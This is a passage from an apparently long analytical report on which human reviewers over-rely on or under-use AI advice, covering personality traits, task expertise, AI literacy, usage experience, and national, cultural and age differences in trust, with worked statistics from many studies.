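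However, how well early behaviour predicts later reliance may depend on the conditions in which it is measured. In a separate experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timed and untimed shifts. Over-reliance in the first shift predicted over-reliance in the other three only when the first shift was timed. Only 41 people started with an untimed shift, but the result gives employers some reason to test reviewers at their normal pace of work.

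Stability within one session doesn't show that the same people over-rely on a different task or several weeks later. The airport screening data described earlier give some reason to expect lasting differences, since screeners' scores on planted threats, collected over four years, predicted their results in covert tests. But those scores measured how well people searched images, not how they responded to an AI's advice. An employer could test for lasting differences by comparing each reviewer's results on planted errors in different months and on different kinds of output.

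### Mixed results for need for cognition

*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites four earlier studies that linked a higher need for cognition to less over-reliance. One of them, by Buçinca and colleagues, found that people with a higher need for cognition also gained more from designs that force users to think before accepting an answer.

Other results go against the idea. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) tested whether people who enjoy thinking use AI less and found no significant effect, although people more optimistic about AI did use it more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's plans and drafts contained errors. Those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72). They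 may have given the AI's reasoning too much credit, but this is a guess.

These studies measured different behaviours. A person who enjoys thinking might use AI as often as anyone else and still check its answers more carefully. Even so, the findings are too inconsistent for an employer to assume that an applicant who enjoys thinking will be a good reviewer.

### The Big Five

The evidence on the Big Five is weaker still, and most of it concerns attitudes. *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) combined 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI. The average correlations between trust and the Big Five traits ranged from −0.05 for conscientiousness to 0.11 for extraversion and for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism. At a correlation of 0.11, about 54% of the people in the higher-scoring half on a trait would also be in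 the more trusting half, compared with 50% by chance.

Strong effects in opposite directions can average out to near zero. For openness the average correlation was 0.04, but Yu estimated that 80% of the true correlations in different settings lie between −0.31 and 0.40. Results from research on automated driving also conflict. In one study described in *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology*, people high in openness trusted the automation less, monitored it more often and took over the driving earlier and for longer. Another study found no link between openness and trust, and a third got conflicting results.

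Results for conscientiousness also differ between samples. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), more conscientious people trusted the AI more. But in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), more conscientious people considered an AI's predictions less valid, reliable and useful. The other four traits had no significant effect in that study.

Part of the reason is that an "attitude to AI" can mean several things. *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a survey of 1,530 South Korean adults, asked separately how people felt about AI, how functional they thought it was and how sociable. Conscientious people rated AI as more functional but less sociable. Neurotic people had more negative emotions about it but rated it as more sociable. Either trait could therefore be linked to a favourable or an unfavourable view of AI, depending on the question asked.

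Even studies of "dependence" on AI may not measure behaviour. Zhang, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, surveyed 502 users of text-generating AI in China and South Korea and grouped them by personality. Among experienced users, the "well-adjusted" group reported the most dependence on AI, but also relatively high critical thinking. They may rely on AI and check it carefully, or they may simply think well of themselves, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

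Sharan and Romano (2020), in *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust*, observed behaviour by asking 171 adults to guess over ten rounds whether a hidden card would be higher or lower than the one before it. Some received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI or from earlier players, and the researchers counted how often people's answers matched them. More neurotic people showed less trust. But players had little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one, so the game could at most measure a general readiness to accept advice.

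Yu's analysis contains one hint that personality may affect attitudes and behaviour differently. Conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.04 with trusting attitudes (six studies) and −0.12 with trusting behaviour (seven studies), but the difference was not significant. A reviewer who thinks well of a system but still checks its work would be valuable, though relying on it less is useful only if the outputs the reviewer rejects are wrong.

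### Personal traits compared with features of the system

Meta-analyses differ on how much trust depends on the person. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) compares two of them. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues found that trust in robots depended mainly on the robot, and little on the person or the surroundings. In 2021, Kaplan and colleagues applied the same three categories to AI and found that characteristics of the person and the setting also significantly predicted trust. The later finding is a reason to consider the person, but a significant effect can still be small, and personal characteristics include far more than personality.

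Yu's figures allow a rough comparison of effect sizes. The two right-hand columns give the correlations for trust measured as an attitude and trust measured as behaviour.

| Factor | Average correlation with trust | With attitudes | With behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's information | 0.37 | – | – |
| Transparency of the AI | 0.26 | – | – |
| Performance of the AI | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
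| General propensity to trust | 0.25 | – | – |
| Agreeableness | 0.10 | – | – |
| Conscientiousness | −0.05 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

In the first column, the system's features have clearly larger correlations than the Big Five. For behaviour, the difference almost disappears. Performance has a correlation of 0.14, about the same size as the −0.12 for conscientiousness. The figure for performance is more dependable because it comes from 13 studies with 6,412 people, while the one for conscientiousness comes from seven with 1,164. The comparison also depends on what experimenters chose to vary. An experiment that compares a terrible system with an excellent one will find a larger effect of performance than one that compares two good systems.

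A low correlation between a system's performance and people's behaviour is bad for oversight, because it suggests that people only slightly adjust what they accept when the system gets better or worse. For an employer, improving the system or the information it provides is still a safer investment than screening applicants' personalities, because a better system makes fewer errors even if reviewers don't change.

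### Which traits affect the criterion, sensitivity or consultation

Some traits most plausibly affect the criterion, others sensitivity, and others only whether someone consults an AI at all.

| Trait | Most plausible effect | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Criterion: trusting people need more suspicion before they reject an answer. They also consult AI more. | Fairly consistent, but Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task |
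| Need for closure | Criterion: people who want a definite answer accept more advice | One result, close to the limit of significance |
| Conscientiousness | Possibly the criterion: conscientious people may accept less | Small and uncertain |
| Fluid intelligence | Sensitivity | Good on reasoning puzzles, untested here on professional review |
| Need for cognition | Sensitivity, and possibly consultation | Mixed |
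| Belief that AI is capable | Mainly consultation | One direct comparison |
| Other Big Five traits | Attitudes, with no dependable effect on review | Many studies, but few of behaviour |

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) directly compares asking for AI advice with relying on it. People who thought generative AI was more capable asked for its advice more often, but once they had the advice, their beliefs about AI mostly didn't predict whether they relied on it. In most formal reviews the AI's output is already on the screen, so a trait that only affects whether people ask for advice will make little difference. It matters more where reviewers can choose to ask an AI for a second opinion.

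Fluid intelligence looks like the most promising trait in the table, but each puzzle contained everything needed to find the answer, so a good reasoner could always catch the chatbot's mistake. A reviewer checking a medical summary may need to know that a dose is unusual for a child, which they can't work out by reasoning alone.

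## Allowing for expertise, knowledge of AI and experience of using it

Employers often want "experienced" people to review AI outputs, but experience can mean skill at the task, knowledge of AI or time spent using AI. These don't have to go together, and each predicts something different about how a person will review. A pharmacist who has checked prescriptions for twenty years may have the medical experience needed to spot a wrong dose for a child, but may never have used a chatbot. A computer science graduate may understand how language models work and know nothing about medicines. An office worker may use a chatbot every day without learning much about either.

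### Skill at the task

A skilled reviewer has better evidence of their own to compare with the AI's output, so skill should improve sensitivity. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested this with mammograms. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

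| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss the gap between the groups. If 5% of suggestions were wrong, these rates would give the inexperienced group an overall accuracy of about 77% and the very experienced group about 80%.

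The drop from one column to the next probably overstates the harm, because it also includes the help that radiologists got from correct suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem by comparing readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the very experienced readers may be more susceptible than they appear here.

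A much larger study seems to contradict both experiments. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined how AI affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much the AI helped or harmed a radiologist's performance.

The results may be compatible, because AI's overall effect depends on both the errors it prevents and the errors it causes. Suppose that over 100 scans, correct suggestions fix 12 of a novice's mistakes and wrong suggestions cause 10 new ones. For an expert, correct suggestions fix 5 mistakes and wrong ones cause 3. Both read two more scans correctly with AI, although the novice follows far more bad advice. Experience could therefore predict fairly well who will catch AI's errors, even if it is a poor predictor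 of who benefits from AI.

### Physicians who followed meaningless labels

Expertise also helps only when it applies to the task. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. After each decision, the physicians learned immediately whether the patient had recovered.

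The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

Following the labels made them look accurate, because the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug more often. At those treatment rates, about 19 of these 30 patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate under either label. A hospital could make the same error if it judges an AI tool by its patients' outcomes while its staff treat patients according to the tool's labels.

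In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero for both.

In the first experiment, neither physicians' general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly predicted how much the labels affected their treatment decisions. Vinas and colleagues had previously found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, in a version that did not attribute the labels to an AI. The physicians might therefore have responded the same way to any official-looking label.

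The experiment is a hard test of expertise, because the physicians had no medical history, symptoms or knowledge of the disease to draw on. They also didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI, and may have assumed that someone had. Physicians who review AI outputs in their own specialty have far more to draw on. But reviewers with the right job title can still be in a similar position, for example when an AI system gives a risk score and the file doesn't contain the information the score is based on.

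### Physicians who discounted a test because it came from AI

Danish physicians made the opposite mistake when they had evidence of their own. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians six written cases of a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection from the symptoms, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. One randomly chosen group saw the result of a dipstick, a familiar strip test, and the other saw a prediction from an imaginary AI tool that used the patient's records. Both groups received the same accuracy figures: 80% of infected patients get a positive result, and 60% of uninfected patients get a negative one.

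A positive result is twice as likely for an infected patient (80%) as for an uninfected one (40%), so it should double a physician's estimated odds of infection. A negative result is a third as likely (20% against 60%), so it should cut the odds to a third. The table uses the average weights estimated by Huang and colleagues to show how a physician who starts at 50% would revise that estimate.

| Result | Where the estimate should end | With the dipstick label | With the AI label |
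|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Across all the cases, physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians largely ignored the results, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

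General distrust of AI can't fully explain this. Physicians who did use the AI's results reacted to positive ones as strongly as the other group reacted to a positive dipstick, but they still reacted too little to negative ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to training. Physicians learn that a negative dipstick of this type is good for ruling out an infection, but they had no such rule for the AI tool, even after seeing its accuracy figures. As a result, they were 38% less likely to drop a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. A professional's expertise in reading particular instruments may not carry over to a new AI system.

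Huang and colleagues also linked the answers to Danish health records to look for traits that predicted who ignored the AI. Age, gender, familiarity with generative AI and several measures of prescribing quality did not predict it. The clearest difference was that physicians who used the AI's results were more likely to work in clinics that held many consultations by video or email. In their written comments, those who ignored the AI tended to mention scepticism or a lack of transparency, while those who used it tended to mention its accuracy or the extra data behind it. An employer could have identified the physicians who ignored the AI by asking what they thought of it, but not by reading their CVs.

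In the last part of the experiment, physicians saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick result added no information. These physicians changed their estimates about as much as those who read that the two results were independent. A reviewer who checks an AI summary against the document it came from could make the same mistake by counting a match as a second source for a claim, when it shows that the AI copied the claim correctly.

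The physicians in these two studies had similar training but made opposite errors. Those who treated an invented disease had little information besides the AI's label and relied on it too much, while the Danish physicians had symptoms they knew how to interpret and gave the AI too little weight. Skill at the task gives reviewers an alternative to the AI's answer, but it doesn't ensure that they will weigh the two well.

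### The curve in knowledge of AI

Knowledge of AI could work differently from task skill, by helping a reviewer anticipate where a system is likely to fail. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, those who know a little would rely on it too much, and those who know a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. They expected a little knowledge to make people confident without teaching them AI's limits. Psychologists call this overconfidence among beginners the Dunning–Kruger effect.

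About 9,000 adults in nine countries took part in the experiment. They had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also gave each person an AI background score from 0 to 1. A two-question quiz made up one fifth of the score, exposure to AI as a topic two fifths, and experience of programming and of AI products the other two fifths.

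The table shows the estimated chance that a person would switch their answer after an AI recommendation.

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, self-reported | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge, from the quiz | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience, self-reported | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve for the combined score comes from an equation with a squared term. If x is the score, then

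log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x²

Switching rises and then falls as scores increase, because the first term dominates at low scores and the second at high ones. The peak is at 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, on the rising side. But in the raw data, switching peaked near the average score of about 0.23, so the position of the peak is uncertain.

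The fall at the highest scores is also less certain than it looks in the table. The equation gives 16% only for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where it gives about 19%, roughly the rate for people with no AI background. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The rise from low to middling knowledge is therefore better supported than the idea that experts rely on AI less than beginners do.

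A more basic problem is that switching is not the same as over-reliance, because half of the recommendations were right. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than creating one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is a hint that knowledge of AI improves sensitivity, at least in people who are weak at the task.

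### What West Point cadets can show about training

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, which teaches all its students about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The last three rows show results for the easier aircraft, which participants could identify by comparing them with a guide.

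| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

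The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often on either measure. The second is closer to an over-reliance rate.

The last row misleadingly makes both groups look equally averse to good advice. The cadets "rejected" correct advice on 229 of 516 trials, which is 89% of the correct advice they received if the advice was right on half of the trials, as the design implies. Since the cadets were good at the task, many of these "rejections" must have come from people who already had the right answer. Both groups switched on about one in ten of the trials with correct advice, but the cadets probably had fewer mistakes to correct, so they may have accepted useful corrections more readily than the comparison group did. Relative AI reliance, described earlier, would show whether they did, because it counts only cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.

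The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the comparison group. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible, but it could not help anyone in this experiment because the advisers were wrong equally often under either description.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point chooses its students, who may already have been more careful before they arrived. The cadets took the survey at their course director's request for a small amount of course credit, while the comparison group was members of the public in nine countries. The surveys were also three years apart, and many people first used AI tools during that time.

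Another possible explanation is that many people in the comparison group did not understand the task or try hard at it. They scored 52% in practice, with no time limit and a clear view of each aircraft, when guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. Someone who has guessed has little reason to defend the guess against advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI, and the cadets still did better. But five practice rounds are a noisy measure of skill, so the adjustment can remove only part of this difference.

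In the same analysis, people with a higher AI background score were no less likely to follow wrong advice, so it doesn't support the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets' advantage came from something the score didn't capture, which could be training in making decisions, selection, motivation or attention. An academy could find out whether an AI course helps by giving one to a randomly chosen half of a year group and testing everyone afterwards.

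### Why tested and self-rated literacy disagree

Employers can measure AI literacy with a quiz or by asking people how much they know. Asking is quicker, but the two methods may give opposite predictions.

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people who knew less about AI were usually keener to use it. In one of their studies, 234 students took a 25-question test and then rated how they would use a chatbot for four written assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer went with an average rating 0.05 lower, or about half a point lower for ten more correct answers. Of 301 people asked to predict the relationship, 64% thought that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more.

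Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may think that a system needs a sense of humour to predict whether a joke is funny, and be awed that it can. Someone who knows that the system matches patterns is less impressed. In another study, with 1,000 participants, people with low scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more, but were still more interested in using it, so their interest did not come from a better opinion of AI in general.

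If this explanation is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. In a study of 1,006 people, it reversed for those tasks. People with low scores were more willing than people with high scores to give AI tasks that seemed distinctively human, but less willing to give it other tasks. Reviewers who know little about AI may therefore be more impressed by outputs such as a sympathetic letter or a judgement of character than by a calculation.

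*Personalized to Persuade*, discussed earlier for its findings on personality, used self-ratings and got a different result. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for flood barriers, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. More than half of those who had approved the budget changed their minds. People who said they were familiar with more AI terms were more likely to side with the assistant, even though they rated its competence lower.

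Neither study measured over-reliance. Tully and colleagues mostly asked about willingness to use AI, and the flood budget had no right answer. This difference in what they measured may explain part of their disagreement. But self-ratings also reflect confidence, and people who feel they understand AI may be too sure they can tell when its arguments are good. Similarly, the Greek teachers who rated their own technological literacy highly were the ones who left harsh AI grades unchanged.

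The aircraft experiment measured both self-reported familiarity with AI and quiz scores in the same people, so the two can be roughly compared. People who reported the most familiarity switched to the AI's answer slightly more often than those who reported the least (22% against 19%). People with the highest quiz scores switched less often than those with the lowest (16% against 22%). This fits the idea that knowing about AI and feeling familiar with it have different effects, though very few people got full marks on the quiz.

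Reviewers who rate their own knowledge highly but score badly on a test are the ones to worry about, and an employer needs both the self-rating and the test to identify them. The content of the test matters too. One of the two quiz questions in the aircraft experiment asked people to name the main types of machine learning, but knowing these is little help in spotting a false citation. A more useful test would show reviewers some of the system's past outputs and ask which ones they would check first.

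### What changes with hours of use

People who use AI a lot might learn its typical mistakes, or they might get used to accepting what it produces. In *Personalized to Persuade*, frequent chatbot users trusted the assistant more but were not significantly more likely to follow it. Familiarity with AI did not predict how AI affected the radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues, or whether the Danish physicians used the AI tool. However, self-reported use is a crude measure, and companies that sell AI agents can record what users do.

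In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined records from Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent work and interrupt it if needed. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and that share rises with experience. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions of experience.

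Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop reviewing every action and step in only when needed. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt later, so some interruptions may replace refusals. Users also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it, leaving a more satisfied group of experienced users.

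The strategy also depends on the work. A programmer can watch an agent, run the code and undo a bad change, but a reviewer who approves a benefits decision or a medical summary may have only one chance to stop an error, and nothing on the screen will show it.

Approval can become automatic, so continuing to approve every action isn't necessarily safer. In *Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe this problem at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. After enough repeated requests for permission, they write, "people stop reading carefully". They give this as a reason for a feature that adjusts how much an agent may do without asking.

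An experienced reviewer who has learned where to look will approve more outputs in less time than in their first week, but so will one who has stopped checking. The two can't be told apart from a log of approvals, but they can be by planting errors in the outputs and seeing who catches them.

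## Allowing for age, gender, country and culture

An employer usually knows a reviewer's age, gender and country before it knows how that person uses AI. Surveys find wide gaps in trust between countries, smaller gaps between age groups and almost none between men and women. But most surveys record what people say about AI, and the average for a country or age group is a poor guide to which outputs one reviewer will accept.

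### How much trust differs between countries

The largest recent survey, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, with at least 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers asked how willing people were to rely on an AI system's output, share information with it and trust it in general. They found that 46% were willing to trust AI, with a much higher share in emerging economies than in advanced ones.

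| | Emerging economies | Advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI | 57% | 39% |
| Accept the use of AI at least moderately | 84% | 65% |
| Employees willing to trust AI at work | 63% | 45% |
| Use AI at least every few months | 80% | 58% |
| Have had some training in AI | 50% | 32% |
| Have seen or experienced benefits from AI | 82% | 65% |

Trust levels in advanced and emerging economies overlap. Trust ranged from 79% in Nigeria to just over a quarter in Finland and Japan. But more than half of people in Norway, Spain, Israel and Singapore were willing to trust AI, compared with 41% in Poland, which is classed as an emerging economy. Each figure is based on about 1,000 people and has a margin of error of about three points, so the order of countries in the middle of the ranking is unreliable.

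Other surveys find a similar pattern with different questions. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found more people concerned than excited about AI across 25 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys by Ipsos, Pew and others in more than 30 countries, describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic and North America and Europe as more sceptical. These questions are less relevant to review work than questions about trust, because someone can worry about what AI will do to society and still accept its summary of a contract.

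### Why people in emerging economies report more trust

One explanation is that people in emerging economies use AI more and get more out of it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that AI may fill gaps there, for example where doctors are scarce. This explanation fits the table but doesn't fit every country. The emerging group includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich and have some of the highest levels of trust. Hungarians use AI much less than people in most other emerging economies, yet more than half of them trust it.

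Changes over time also suggest that exposure to AI doesn't simply increase trust. In 17 countries that the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. In Japan, the share willing to rely on it fell from 43% to 21%. At any one time, people who use AI more tend to trust it more, but trust can still fall across a population as people experience more of AI's mistakes.

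Confidence in institutions may matter more than use of AI. In a statistical model of the survey answers, the strongest predictor of trust was the combined belief that current laws make AI safe and that companies, governments and other bodies will use it in the public interest. Its coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. Once the model allowed for these, living in an emerging economy had almost no effect of its own on acceptance. Stanford HAI reports a similar pattern in Southeast Asia, where people are also the most trusting of their own governments to regulate AI.

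The model probably overstates the role of institutions. It accounts for 79% of the variation in trust, which is very high for a survey. One likely reason is that the questions overlap, since being confident that organisations will use AI well is close to trusting AI. Evidence also supports the reverse explanation, that people turn to AI because they distrust the humans in charge. Zhang, Jing and Gu (2026), in *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?*, cite research in which people from more corrupt countries more strongly preferred algorithms to human decision-makers.

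Explanations based on cultural values usually contrast East Asia with the West. On this account, Western traditions treat the human mind as unique and encourage people to see AI as a tool, while East Asians more readily accept machines in social roles. People in collectivist cultures may also be more willing to rely on a system's decision than on their own judgement. Cultural values could explain part of the gap in trust between China and the United States, but they don't easily explain the high trust in Nigeria or the low trust in Japan.

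The gap could also come partly from how people answer questionnaires. In some places people may tend to agree with any statement, or to choose the ends of a scale. But if people in emerging economies simply chose higher numbers, they would also report more worry about AI. Instead they report less, with 56% feeling at least moderately worried, compared with more than 60% in advanced economies.

Some of the gap between countries may also come from differences in who answers surveys. The survey ran online, and half of its participants had a university education. In countries where fewer people are online, a panel is likely to draw more heavily on the young, the educated and the well-off, and all three groups trust AI more. These explanations can all be true at once, and a single round of the survey can't show how much each contributes.

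### When countries and individuals point in opposite directions

The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?*, which compared responses to AI and to humans, found stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use, and stronger appreciation in countries with low unemployment. Perhaps people who feel secure in their jobs welcome AI more readily, but that is a guess. Education, internet use and national income tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

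In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 52% of people with a university education were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of those without. The previous finding, by contrast, might suggest that educated people are more averse to AI. The two findings use different measures, so they may not be strictly comparable, but they could both be true, as an invented example with two countries shows.

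| | Share of graduates | Trust among graduates | Trust among others | Trust overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 65% | 55% | 57% |
| Country B | 60% | 43% | 33% | 39% |

In both countries, graduates trust AI more than other people do. Yet average trust is lower in the country with more graduates, because something else about that country lowers everyone's trust. Statisticians use the term "ecological fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds between the people in them. Similarly, a country's unemployment rate can't show whether an unemployed person trusts AI less than a neighbour who has a job.

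Group averages predict individuals poorly, even when they correctly show which group is more trusting. In the emerging economies, 63% of employees trust AI at work, compared with 45% in the advanced economies. If employees were paired at random, one from each group, both would give the same answer in about 49% of pairs. In 35%, only the employee from the emerging economy would trust AI, and in 17%, only the employee from the advanced economy would.

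### Chinese and American answers compared

Zhang and colleagues asked 289 Chinese and 288 American adults to rate from 1 to 5 how much they trusted AI and various people. They asked separately about AI with a physical body, such as a robot, and AI without one, such as a chatbot.

| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Family, familiar relatives and close friends | 4.53 | 4.37 |
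| AI with a body | 4.05 | 3.46 |
| AI without a body | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| Unfamiliar relatives and ordinary friends | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Strangers | 2.34 | 2.29 |

Participants in both countries trusted AI less than close friends and family but much more than strangers. Chinese participants rated their trust in AI about 0.6 points higher than Americans did, while the two groups rated other people almost identically. This suggests that the gap doesn't come from a general habit of choosing higher numbers, which would have raised the Chinese ratings of people as well.

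In both countries in the study, participants who trusted other people more also trusted AI more, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.31. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust AI because they distrust humans. But the questions covered friends, relatives and strangers, and someone could trust all of those and still prefer an algorithm to a corrupt official.

A difference of 0.6 points is fairly large for this kind of research, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal, mainly because the Americans' ratings varied more. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Chinese participant would trust a chatbot-like AI more than a randomly chosen American would about 68% of the time. A manager who assumed that a Chinese colleague always trusts such an AI more than an American colleague does would be wrong for nearly a third of pairs.

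The samples were not typical of either country. Participants came from online research platforms and were aged 18 to 50, with an average age of about 28. Among the Chinese participants, 96% had at least an undergraduate degree, compared with 71% of the Americans, so education may account for part of the gap. Participants also answered only one question about each type of AI, and the examples were confusing because smart speakers appeared as AI with a body, while Tmall Genie, a Chinese smart speaker, appeared as AI without one.

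Zhang and colleagues also looked for differences in how trust forms, where the measurement problems are more serious. General readiness to trust others helped to explain the link between having been deceived in the past and trusting embodied AI among the Chinese participants, but not among the Americans. However, the four questions on readiness to trust had a reliability of 0.72 in China and only 0.26 in the United States, where people's answers to the four questions were barely consistent with one another. By the formula given earlier for noisy measures, a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as about 0.25 in the Chinese data and 0.15 in the American data, even if every other measure were perfect. The cultural difference could therefore be partly due to the questionnaire working less well in the United States.

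Zhang and colleagues suggest why it worked badly. One item is about preferring to trust others despite sometimes suffering for it. Chinese participants may have read this as a statement about how people ought to behave, and Americans as a judgement about when trusting someone is sensible. Careful translation alone does not guarantee that a question works the same way in every group, a property researchers call measurement invariance.

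### From national attitudes to accepted errors

None of these surveys planted an error to see who would catch it. Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment in nine countries came closer, because some of the recommendations it gave participants were wrong. A good test of national differences would give people in each country the same outputs, with the same errors, and compare their rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

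A rough calculation suggests that the survey gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies implies only a small difference in reliance. If trust follows a normal distribution, the gap between 63% and 45% of employees is about 0.46 standard deviations. Multiplying this by 0.15, the average correlation between trust in automation and reliance on it described earlier, gives an expected difference in reliance of about 0.07 standard deviations. About 53% of reviewers in emerging economies would then rely on AI more than the average reviewer in an advanced economy does, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a correlation of 0.30, the figure would be about 56%.

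The calculation assumes that nationality affects reliance only through trust, which may be wrong. Gillespie and colleagues asked employees how often they verified AI output, considered its limitations and questioned it in other ways. Those who trusted AI more reported doing this less (a coefficient of −0.24), and those with more AI literacy, mostly self-rated, reported doing it more (0.41). Employees in emerging economies are higher on both trust and literacy. These effects work in opposite directions, so the surveys don't show whether those employees check AI output more or less than employees elsewhere.

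### Age

Younger people trust AI more. In the 47-country survey, 51% of people aged 18 to 34 were willing to trust it, compared with 38% of those aged 55 and over. The younger group was also much more likely to report at least moderate knowledge of AI (71% compared with 33%).

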